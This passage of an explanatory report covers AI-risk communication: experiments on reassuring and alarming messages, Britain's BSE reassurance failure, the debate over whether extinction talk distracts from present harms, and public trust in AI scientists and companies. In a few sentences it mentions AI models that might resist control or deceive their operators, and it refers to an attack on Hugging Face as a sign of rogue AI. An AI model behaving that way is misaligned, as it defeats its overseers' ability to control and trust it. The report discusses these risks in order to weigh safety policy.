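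Mark Zuckerberg once said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell compares this to saying that nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". A person can want both AI's benefits and precautions, and without precautions we may lose the benefits after an accident.

Etzioni also compared Hawking's and Musk's fears to those of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell answers that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, all pioneers of computing or AI, raised similar concerns. A speaker's ignorance or bad motive is a reason to trust them less, but it doesn't make their claim false. Still, attacks on the speaker may work well on the public, because people who can't evaluate an argument have to decide whether to trust the person making it.

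### From reassurance to neglect

The argument that reassurance reduces safety effort has five steps:

1. People hear the reassurance.
2. They believe it.
3. They care less about the danger as a result.
4. Because they care less, they put less pressure on developers and governments.
5. Developers and governments respond by doing less about safety.

Some people drop out at each step between hearing a reassurance and acting on it. Suppose that 60% of the public hear a reassurance, half of them believe it, 40% of the believers care less, and a quarter of those stop pressing others to act. Only 3% of the public would have changed their behaviour. That could still matter a great deal, because few people ever write to a politician about AI.

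A reassurance about extinction may not lower attention to the risk, because someone who had never thought about AI causing extinction might first learn of the idea from an expert denying it. People who believe the reassurance may also keep supporting safety rules, since some Americans support safety standards without fearing for human survival. Reassurance would probably have more effect on how much voters prioritize the issue, which matters because a politician who hears nothing from them has little reason to spend time on a safety bill.

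The argument also leaves out the direct effect reassurances may have on developers and officials, who hear them too and may believe them. An engineer who thinks loss of control is 50 years away has less reason to spend a month testing for it, whatever the public thinks.

By this argument, reassurance is harmful only if the neglected work was worth doing. If the danger really is tiny, people who hear an accurate reassurance are right to turn to other problems.

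### What experiments have found

The nearest experiments test optimistic messages about AI, and these do more to improve people's opinion of it than to weaken their support for regulation. In a media-framing experiment in May 2024, researchers gave a control group of 1,330 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. Another 829 also read a mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which promised more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. A further 877 read an article of similar length about what could go wrong in the same areas. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. These are the differences from the control group:

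| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting AI to have good effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant effect | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant effect | +0.31 |

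The researchers predicted that the benefits article would make regulation seem less important, but it did not. People who become more hopeful about AI in medicine may still want someone to check the software.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The people who remained in the two article groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Both articles also covered several subjects, so it is impossible to tell which part had the effect.

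An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested single-sentence messages. Reading that AI could solve many of the world's problems made almost no difference to support for developing AI, which was 59% among people who read that message and 58% among those who read none. Support was 55% among people who read that AI could bring many dangers and even the end of humanity.

Brodeur and colleagues came closest to finding that good news weakens support for regulation, but their full results are less clear than their abstract suggests. Their positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with other measures. The negative text compared AI's electricity use with Ireland's. Answers ran from −100 to 100:

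| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Support for regulation was 4.2 points lower among readers of the positive text, but this result misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the text had no effect, a fall at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. The version that cited a news article lowered support by a statistically significant 6 points, while the version that cited scientists had no significant effect. Even if the 4.2-point fall is real, it is small. The control group averaged about 42, so readers of the positive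 text would still favour stricter rules on average.

Belief about the environment changed about five times as much as support for regulation, which is what we would expect if only some of the people who believe a message go on to want a different policy. The positive text did not make people more optimistic about AI's effect on humanity, but the negative text made them more pessimistic. Perhaps bad news about one part of a subject affects people's views of the rest more than good news does. But the positive text was about heating buildings and the negative one was about AI in general, so the difference in subject could explain the result just as well.

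A comforting message can even increase support for regulation. Roniger's hopeful article did, though it was only partly a reassurance because it explained the danger as well as the work to reduce it.

None of these experiments had an expert tell people that loss of control is far off or that developers are managing the risk. The optimistic texts mostly described benefits, as did the benefit headlines in the University of Zurich's experiments. Someone can believe that AI will cure diseases and still fear it, so a message about benefits is a poor substitute for one that denies the danger. A better experiment would show one group a statement such as "superintelligence is at least 30 years away" and then ask all participants how much public money should go to safety research this year.

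### The reassurance about British beef

Britain's handling of mad cow disease is a well-documented case of reassurance weakening precautions. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other animals. Officials acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. They suspected that BSE came from scrapie, a similar disease in sheep, which had never been shown to harm people who ate the meat. But nobody could be sure where BSE came from or whether it would be equally harmless to people.

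At first the Ministry of Agriculture kept mad cow disease quiet. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, quote an official who feared that requiring farmers to report cases might suggest to the public that "we know something they don't". In June 1988 a new expert committee insisted that sick cattle be kept out of the food supply. The ministry did not ban the use of brains and some other offal from apparently healthy cattle until November 1989. Between mid-1988 and the end of 1989, people ate an estimated 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway to developing the disease.

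In May 1990 the British government's scientific advisers told it that nobody could justify saying categorically that BSE (mad cow disease) posed no risk to humans. A few weeks later, the agriculture minister told Parliament there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to people.

By 2000 more than 80 people, most of them young, were dead or thought to be dying. Lord Phillips, a judge, led an inquiry into what had gone wrong, and The Independent covered its report in *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances*. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concludes that the government did not lie. It says that ministers believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist over-reaction, but that their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". A passage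 from the Phillips report, reproduced by the Infected Blood Inquiry, gives the impression that BSE could not infect people as a significant reason why the public felt betrayed in 1996.

The BSE Inquiry also found that many people carried out the safety measures less rigorously because they believed BSE was no threat to human life. The government had not told the people enforcing the measures that human lives might depend on them. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks beef is safe has little reason to take care to remove every piece of spinal cord. Reassurance therefore weakened the precautions even without a change in public pressure. Even officials who could see the danger on paper felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen, according to the report as quoted by The Independent.

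Historians of the case disagree about motives. The Phillips inquiry concluded that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that the ministry had the contradictory jobs of promoting the food industry and protecting the public, and that it put the industry's profits and limiting public spending first. They cite a 1988 note in which the minister's private secretary explained why the minister had rejected compensation for slaughtering sick cattle. The minister wanted to know where the savings would come from and thought the plan would damage exports. The note is strong evidence about that decision, but it doesn't show that ministers were insincere when they called the risk remote, because people often find it easy to believe what suits them.

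The comparison with AI is strongest in how the advisers' uncertainty was lost before their advice reached the public. If a researcher says "we have found no evidence that this model would resist control", a politician may repeat it as "the model is safe". AI companies also resemble the ministry, since they profit from their systems while testing them for danger. A company that tells its staff the danger is remote could make them less careful, as happened with the people enforcing the beef rules.

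The two cases differ in several ways:

- The ministry controlled most of the early information and gave out a consistent message. AI experts contradict each other in public, and several heads of AI companies have issued warnings themselves.
- Scientists could gradually find out whether BSE was dangerous. They learned from 1990 onwards that cats could catch it from food, and in 1995 doctors began to find an unusual brain disease in young people. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.
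- A worried shopper could stop buying beef. Nobody can protect themselves from advanced AI by choosing not to use it.

### When reassurance is right

BSE is also a biased example, because reassurances that turn out to be true don't lead to £16 million inquiries. Official reassurances about food or medicine may be right most of the time, but we would remember few of the correct ones. The case shows that reassurance can weaken safety measures, but not how often it does.

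Some fear of AI may well be exaggerated. The Harvard audience arrived with a median estimate ten times that of AI researchers in 2023, although the two groups answered somewhat different questions. If the researchers were right, persuading that audience to halve its estimates would have made it better informed without harming safety.

Exaggerated fear can also do damage. Russell notes that the net nuclear capacity added each year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of what it had been just before Chernobyl. He uses the figure to show that accidents destroy a technology's benefits. But some of the fall may have come from public fear that was out of proportion to the danger, as it was after Three Mile Island. If power companies burned more coal as a result, that fear may have caused deaths.

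The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that AI is better understood as the latest stage in the growing use of mathematics and data over a long period than as a step towards superintelligence. It noted that people still played a central part in the most impressive examples of AI acting on its own. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened this argument. But the general concern is still reasonable, because governments that prepare only for superintelligence could neglect more ordinary problems with AI.

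False alarms also damage trust, which is hard to win back. If the public remembers Coxon's post as a prediction of death by 2030 and nothing terrible has happened by then, many people will ignore the next warning, even if it is better founded. False reassurance damages trust too, as the British government discovered in 1996. Experts can reduce both risks by saying exactly which systems and years they mean, as Coxon did on CNN but not in his post.

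### Deliberate doubt and false balance

A reassurance can also be a political tactic. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), a paper in the collection *AI and the Singularity*, Seth Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim. His main example is the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, when researchers were linking smoking to cancer, the industry encouraged the idea that the science was unsettled and that governments should therefore not regulate. Its audience was officials and the public, so it didn't need to convince scientists.

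Baum saw only hints of this tactic in AI. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation, since earlier exaggerated promises had led to funding cuts. Some company leaders had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation. But only two of 45 projects trying to build artificial general intelligence dismissed the risk.

He expected the tactic to work unusually well if companies adopted it. The people who know most about AI are often the people building it, as if tobacco farmers were also the experts on cancer. Many computer scientists are sincerely sceptical, so a company could quote them without paying anyone. The uncertainty is also hard to remove, because nobody can safely test whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe.

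In 2026, Amodei and Altman publicly called for slower development, which doesn't fit the tobacco pattern neatly. Baum allowed for this too, suggesting that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. This makes his theory hard to test, because a self-interested company could either deny the danger or warn about it. He also accepted that the sceptics might be right, and a company's motive for quoting them wouldn't make them wrong.

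Journalists can unintentionally create similar doubt through false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they are not. A television debate between one researcher who fears extinction and one who finds the idea ridiculous may leave viewers thinking that experts are evenly divided and that nothing needs to be done until they agree. That impression would reassure viewers even though neither guest offered reassurance.

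Whether a debate is falsely balanced depends on the question. Most of the specialists in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so giving each side one guest on that question would make the sceptics look far more numerous than they are. The specialists were much more divided on whether people overstate the risks, so an even debate on that would be fairly accurate. Inviting LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates are at opposite extremes, would balance the two sides but leave out the many researchers in between.

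False balance may also alarm people, if Kasperson and colleagues were right about the effect of open disputes among experts. Someone already uneasy about AI might leave the television debate more worried, while someone who had never thought about it might remain unconcerned. Either way, viewers who decide to wait for the experts to agree are making a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to leave the gas on while two engineers disagree about whether a pipe is leaking.

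## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings agree that AI is dangerous but think the warnings point people at the wrong danger. The distraction hypothesis is their claim that talk of existential risk reduces concern about the harms AI does today, such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses. It has three versions, depending on what the talk is supposed to use up:

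- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction care less about present harms.
- **Media and political attention:** journalists and legislators who spend time on extinction have less time for present harms.
- **Money and talent:** funders and researchers who would have worked on present harms work on extinction instead.

Front-page space and foundation money are limited, so giving more of either to extinction leaves less for other issues. Worry may not be limited in the same way, since people can fear for their jobs and fear extinction at the same time. The public could therefore stay just as concerned about biased software while legislators stop working on it.

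### The case for the hypothesis

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AI companies publish poor research about imaginary dangers, which distracts regulators from present harms. The harms they cite include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. As an example of this distraction, they point to the summer of 2023, when company executives met President Joe Biden and made voluntary commitments on AI risk. Hanna and Bender call the commitments toothless and say they hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real problems.

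The distraction argument is mainly about regulators' attention, and it depends largely on a view about the technology. Hanna and Bender think language models can't understand or reason, so they regard machines going rogue as a fantasy. If they are right, any time regulators spend on extinction is wasted. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could accept everything they write about present harms and still want regulators to spend time on extinction. The attack on Hugging Face has since made it harder to call rogue AI systems a fantasy, though it did not show that they could cause extinction.

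*Nature*'s editors similarly argued in June 2023 that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors also thought that doomsday talk fuelled an international race to build AI and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about rules. Academic ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* blame both the people who make such predictions and the reporters who invite them.

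The events of 2026 only partly fit this account. The critics might have predicted the unenforceable White House accord, but Amodei's later call for legal speed limits is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation. The critics could still reply that speed limits would not help a tenant rejected by a biased program.

### A reply from risk management

The philosopher Price accused *Nature*'s editors of overlooking a basic safety principle: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put the actual risk at about 1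 in 100.

Price suggests that the risk of AI killing everyone should, as a crude limit, be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which is roughly 1 in 10 million. With eight billion people exposed, even that risk amounts to an expected 800 deaths. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a figure of 5%, which is 500,000 times Price's limit. Such estimates are rough, and Price accepts that there are leading scientists on both sides. But he argues that the burden of proof is heavier for people who want to set the danger aside, because they need to be almost certain that it isn't real.

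Price makes a good case that extinction deserves attention, but he doesn't show that this attention takes nothing away from work on present harms. He wants governments to deal with present and future risks together, partly because early decisions about a technology constrain later ones, and he acknowledges that time and money are limited. Regulators may be right to spend time on extinction even if victims of discrimination lose out as a result.

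### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on public concern comes from headline experiments at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered studies, run in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

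Participants saw five headlines, each with its opening text, about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in its tone. Participants then judged possible outcomes of AI in up to three ways:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
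- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant it would be if it happened.

These are the effects of the existential headlines:

| Judgement | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
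| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so even headlines with no effect would have produced three or four "significant" results at the usual 5% threshold. The adjusted p-values account for this.

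The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently make people take immediate harms less seriously. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, although only one of the six is statistically significant after the adjustment.

The remaining estimate is the paper's best evidence for distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce it. The 95% confidence interval in Study 3, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one. Participants in Study 2, half of whom were British, rated one randomly chosen statement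 about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might explain the different results, but the simplest explanation is that Study 2 overestimated the effect or that there isn't one.

In Study 3, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had seen. This agrees with the polls in which extinction ranks below jobs and hacking. Oddly, participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same. Perhaps many people gave a high score to anything serious, which would make the impact question a poor measure of how bad they thought each outcome would be.

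### What the experiments leave open

The questions about capability, likelihood and impact measure beliefs about AI, so they would not show whether people had begun to think less about present harms. Five headlines also cannot have the same effect as years of coverage.

Another limitation of the experiments is that the control group read nothing. In a real newspaper, an article about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests, so to measure what readers lose, researchers would need to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms. Campaigners also have to choose which harms to lead with. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction, so a campaign that opens with extinction may waste its audience's attention without making anyone less concerned about jobs.

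Hoes described the results fairly cautiously, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. A review published the following year, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

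### What fills the news?

If extinction were crowding out other harms, we might expect it to dominate the coverage. It doesn't. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used an AI model to sort the harms it mentioned. Of 16,312 articles reporting at least one harm, these shares covered each kind:

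| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The model put about 15% of a test sample into an irrelevant category, but articles on societal harms outnumbered those on existential harms seven to one, a gap too wide for such errors to explain easily. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

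In a second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), 20% of American articles that reported a negative effect of AI covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That figure is easy to misread because the category includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and the end of civilisation. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on the end of civilisation.

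These shares are averages over nearly three years, so they show no trend and could hide a few weeks in spring 2023 when extinction dominated the front pages. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release and finds that the share of language about warnings roughly tripled. Journalists also wrote more often of "AI risks" without specifying which ones, so the increase can't be attributed to talk of extinction alone.

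Product news may draw more attention away from present harms than talk of extinction does. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British coverage in which nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study came five years before the 2023 extinction statement, so talk of extinction can't have kept present harms out of those articles.

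### Laws and grants

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into its premises and conclude that they are largely unsupported. One premise is that extinction talk leads politicians to write laws about future AI and neglect AI's present harms. They answer that Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud and job displacement. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Another premise is that extinction talk increases investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

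They also rely on Grunewald (2023), who looked for signs that attention to present harms fell after the wave of extinction warnings that spring. Grunewald used five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter follower counts of people who campaign on present harms, grants to their organisations, and a comparison with environmentalism.

Most of the evidence suggests that talk of extinction did not distract from present harms. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings, and several prominent critics, including Bender, gained followers faster. A statistical analysis intended to account for growing general interest in AI showed no clear effect of extinction talk on most of the topics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $0.57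 million over five years. The main evidence for distraction was the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald thought an international summit had good reason to concentrate on global dangers.

Both analyses come from people with a stake in the answer. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics.

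The bigger difficulty is that attention to nearly everything about AI grew after ChatGPT. Suppose a legislature spent 10 hours on AI in 2022, all on present harms, and 20 hours in 2023, of which 8 went to extinction. Time spent on present harms rose by two hours, though their share fell from 100% to 60%. If the legislature would have spent only 10 hours on AI in 2023 without the warnings, the warnings increased the time spent on present harms. If ChatGPT would have pushed the total to 20 hours anyway, the warnings took 8 hours away from present harms. Neither Grunewald's before-and-after figures nor Newsom's bills show which of these happened.

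The funding evidence has the same weakness, and it ends in 2023, after funders had only a few months to change their plans. It rules out an immediate collapse in grants for work on present harms, but we can't tell from it how many young researchers who would have studied discrimination chose to study loss of control instead.

### Do worries about AI reinforce one another?

Psychologists have two rival ideas about how a new danger affects people's worry about other threats. According to the "finite pool of worry", worry about one threat leaves less for others, while according to affect generalisation, it spills over to them. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes both ideas and calls the earlier evidence mixed.

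The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural test of whether a new danger distracts people from an existing one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Concern about climate change hardly fell, and participants still considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites other studies in which worry, online discussion and attention to climate news fell during the pandemic. Perhaps a new danger changes what people talk about more easily than it changes their opinions. If so, talk of extinction would be more likely to reduce news coverage of AI's present harms than public concern about them.

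Two dangers from AI have more in common than a virus and climate change do. Someone who learns that developers can't fully control their most advanced models might reasonably trust hiring software less too. In Hoes and Gilardi's Study 1, the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 3, the effect was smaller and no longer significant after adjustment. The evidence that worries about AI reinforce one another is suggestive at best, though slightly better than the evidence that they compete.

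Campaigners may also help each other without meaning to. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, wrote after the paper appeared that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that people working on AI ethics and people working on AI safety had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

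Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that solving AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. This is plausible for some measures, such as a law that lets independent auditors inspect AI systems, which could help them find both a biased hiring program and a model that deceives its operators. Other measures help with only one kind of danger. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias from training data, which may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A funder who can afford only one still has to choose between that work and research on controlling advanced AI, even if many people worry about both dangers.

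## Whose statements are believed?

People who can't check a claim about AI have to judge the person making it, and competence is only one part of that person's credibility. A mechanic who says your brakes need replacing probably knows about brakes, but he also gets paid to replace them, so you might ask whether he is honest, whether he cares about your safety as much as you do, and what he gains if you believe him.

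People can trust a speaker's intentions but doubt their competence, or the reverse, so a single measure of trust is hard to interpret. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* asks how far people trust AI companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, then averages the answers. Someone who thinks developers mean well but can't control their systems can get the same score as someone who thinks they have control but care only about profit, though the first person would probably want more research and the second a regulator.

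Shared values affect whether people believe a speaker, even when nobody doubts the speaker's knowledge. *The (im-)moral scientist* describes research that found people more inclined to trust scientific findings that fit their moral values. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 Americans, 29% of whom agreed at least somewhat that humanity should not have the power to create AI. Those respondents may find a warning about AI easier to believe than would an equally well-informed person who hopes that AI will cure her illness.

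Honesty and shared values depend on the individual speaker and the listener. What speakers know and what they might gain depend more on their position:

| Speaker | What they know | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researcher | The field, but often not the companies' unreleased models | Grants, attention, a reputation for foresight |
| Company leader | The newest models and their test results | Investment, customers, favourable rules |
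| Departing employee | Part of one company's work, up to the day they left | Attention, a new career, a rise in any shares they kept |
| Journalist | What sources and documents reveal | Readers |
| Politician | Mostly what advisers and lobbyists tell them | Votes and donations |

The people with the best information about advanced AI often have the most money at stake. Academics have less to gain from sales but may have to rely on companies for evidence.

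Americans say they prefer to rely on scientists. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 49% of the 1,036 adults surveyed said they were extremely or very likely to believe that information was factual if scientists had verified it, compared with 19% for federal agencies, 17% for the media and 13% for a business. The question was about facts in general, though, and scientists can't verify a forecast of human extinction the way they can the boiling point of water.

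The most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety include university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). One in five adults trusted nobody, as did about one in four of those who knew most about what current AI can do. The 15% who knew least trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. Company reassurances may therefore be most effective with this group, which is also the least able to spot flaws in them.

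### How Americans rate AI scientists

Americans think less of AI scientists than of scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a national panel to compare the two groups in February 2024 and again in February 2025, when 1,716 people took part. They had asked about climate scientists in November 2023. Each survey had 13 items, scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. These are seven of them:

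| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

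Prudence is only one of several areas in which people rate AI scientists below scientists in general. Walter and colleagues attribute AI scientists' low ratings mainly to prudence, particularly to a belief that AI science has unintended consequences, and AI scientists did get their lowest score on that item. But scientists in general also scored poorly on it, and the gap between the two groups in 2025 was widest on trustworthiness (0.59 points), followed by personal benefit (0.54), shared values (0.52) and unintended consequences (0.52).

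The gap was much smaller on competence (0.26 points) and on cutting corners (0.11). People seem to think that AI scientists are competent and about as careful as other scientists, but that their work will have unintended effects. A person with that view has a reason to believe a scientist's warning, since it confirms what she already suspects, and to doubt a reassurance from the same scientist. Walter and colleagues did not test whether people respond this way.

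More Americans started using AI between the two surveys, but the overall rating of AI scientists did not change significantly. It is unclear whom respondents had in mind, since "AI scientists" could mean university researchers like Bengio or the staff of OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's results suggest that people trust university researchers more.

### What people think the companies want

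Company leaders have a bigger problem with trust. The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. Amodei and Altman had called for slower development earlier that month, but the poll can't show whether this affected trust in them.

The motives people ascribe to AI companies help explain the distrust. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults why these companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the reasons included advancing science and medicine or making tasks easier, so many people must have ascribed both selfish and useful motives to the same companies. Gallup (2026) reports that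 Americans' attitudes towards AI have worsened after improving for two years, and that young adults in particular have become more sceptical of how businesses use it.

These surveys don't show whether people believe company leaders who warn that AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks Altman wants power might dismiss his warning as a trick or conclude that a power-hungry man is building something dangerous. To find out, a pollster would have to ask separately whether people believe company leaders' claims that AI is dangerous and their claims that it is safe.

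People have a low opinion of AI company leaders as a group, but not of every AI company. In a ranking of the reputations of America's 100 most visible brands, reported by Axios (2026), Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th.

### Changing the name on the message

Surveys about trust record what people think of a speaker, but a speaker they distrust might still persuade them. Brodeur and colleagues measured the speaker's effect directly by attributing each of their texts about AI and the environment to either a scientist or a news outlet. The choice made almost no difference. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised belief in AI's environmental benefits by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a news outlet. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The speaker made a statistically significant difference to only one of the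 many outcomes measured. The positive text made people about 9 points keener on an AI-enabled fridge when it came from a scientist than when it came from a news outlet (p = 0.036). With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Speakers may still matter. The news outlet in the experiment was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific expertise, and neither speaker was selling AI. A study of home heating that Brodeur and colleagues cite also found that the content of a message mattered and the messenger didn't, but people have less reason to suspect the motives of someone giving heating advice than of someone raising billions of dollars for AI.

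*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment with a much wider range of speakers. In it, 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post from the social media site Weibo about a risk from AI. The post came from one of six sources: scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI system. Half of the 12 versions described a visible risk and half an invisible one. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post.

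Zhang has released the raw data and the design but does not appear to have published the analysis yet, so it is too early to cite the experiment as evidence for or against any of the six sources. The experiment can also detect only fairly large differences, because each source had about 106 readers. If credibility ratings on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.3, which is a guess, two sources' average ratings would have to differ by about 0.35 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing sources on visible risks alone would leave about 53 readers for each.

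### Are extinction warnings a sales pitch?

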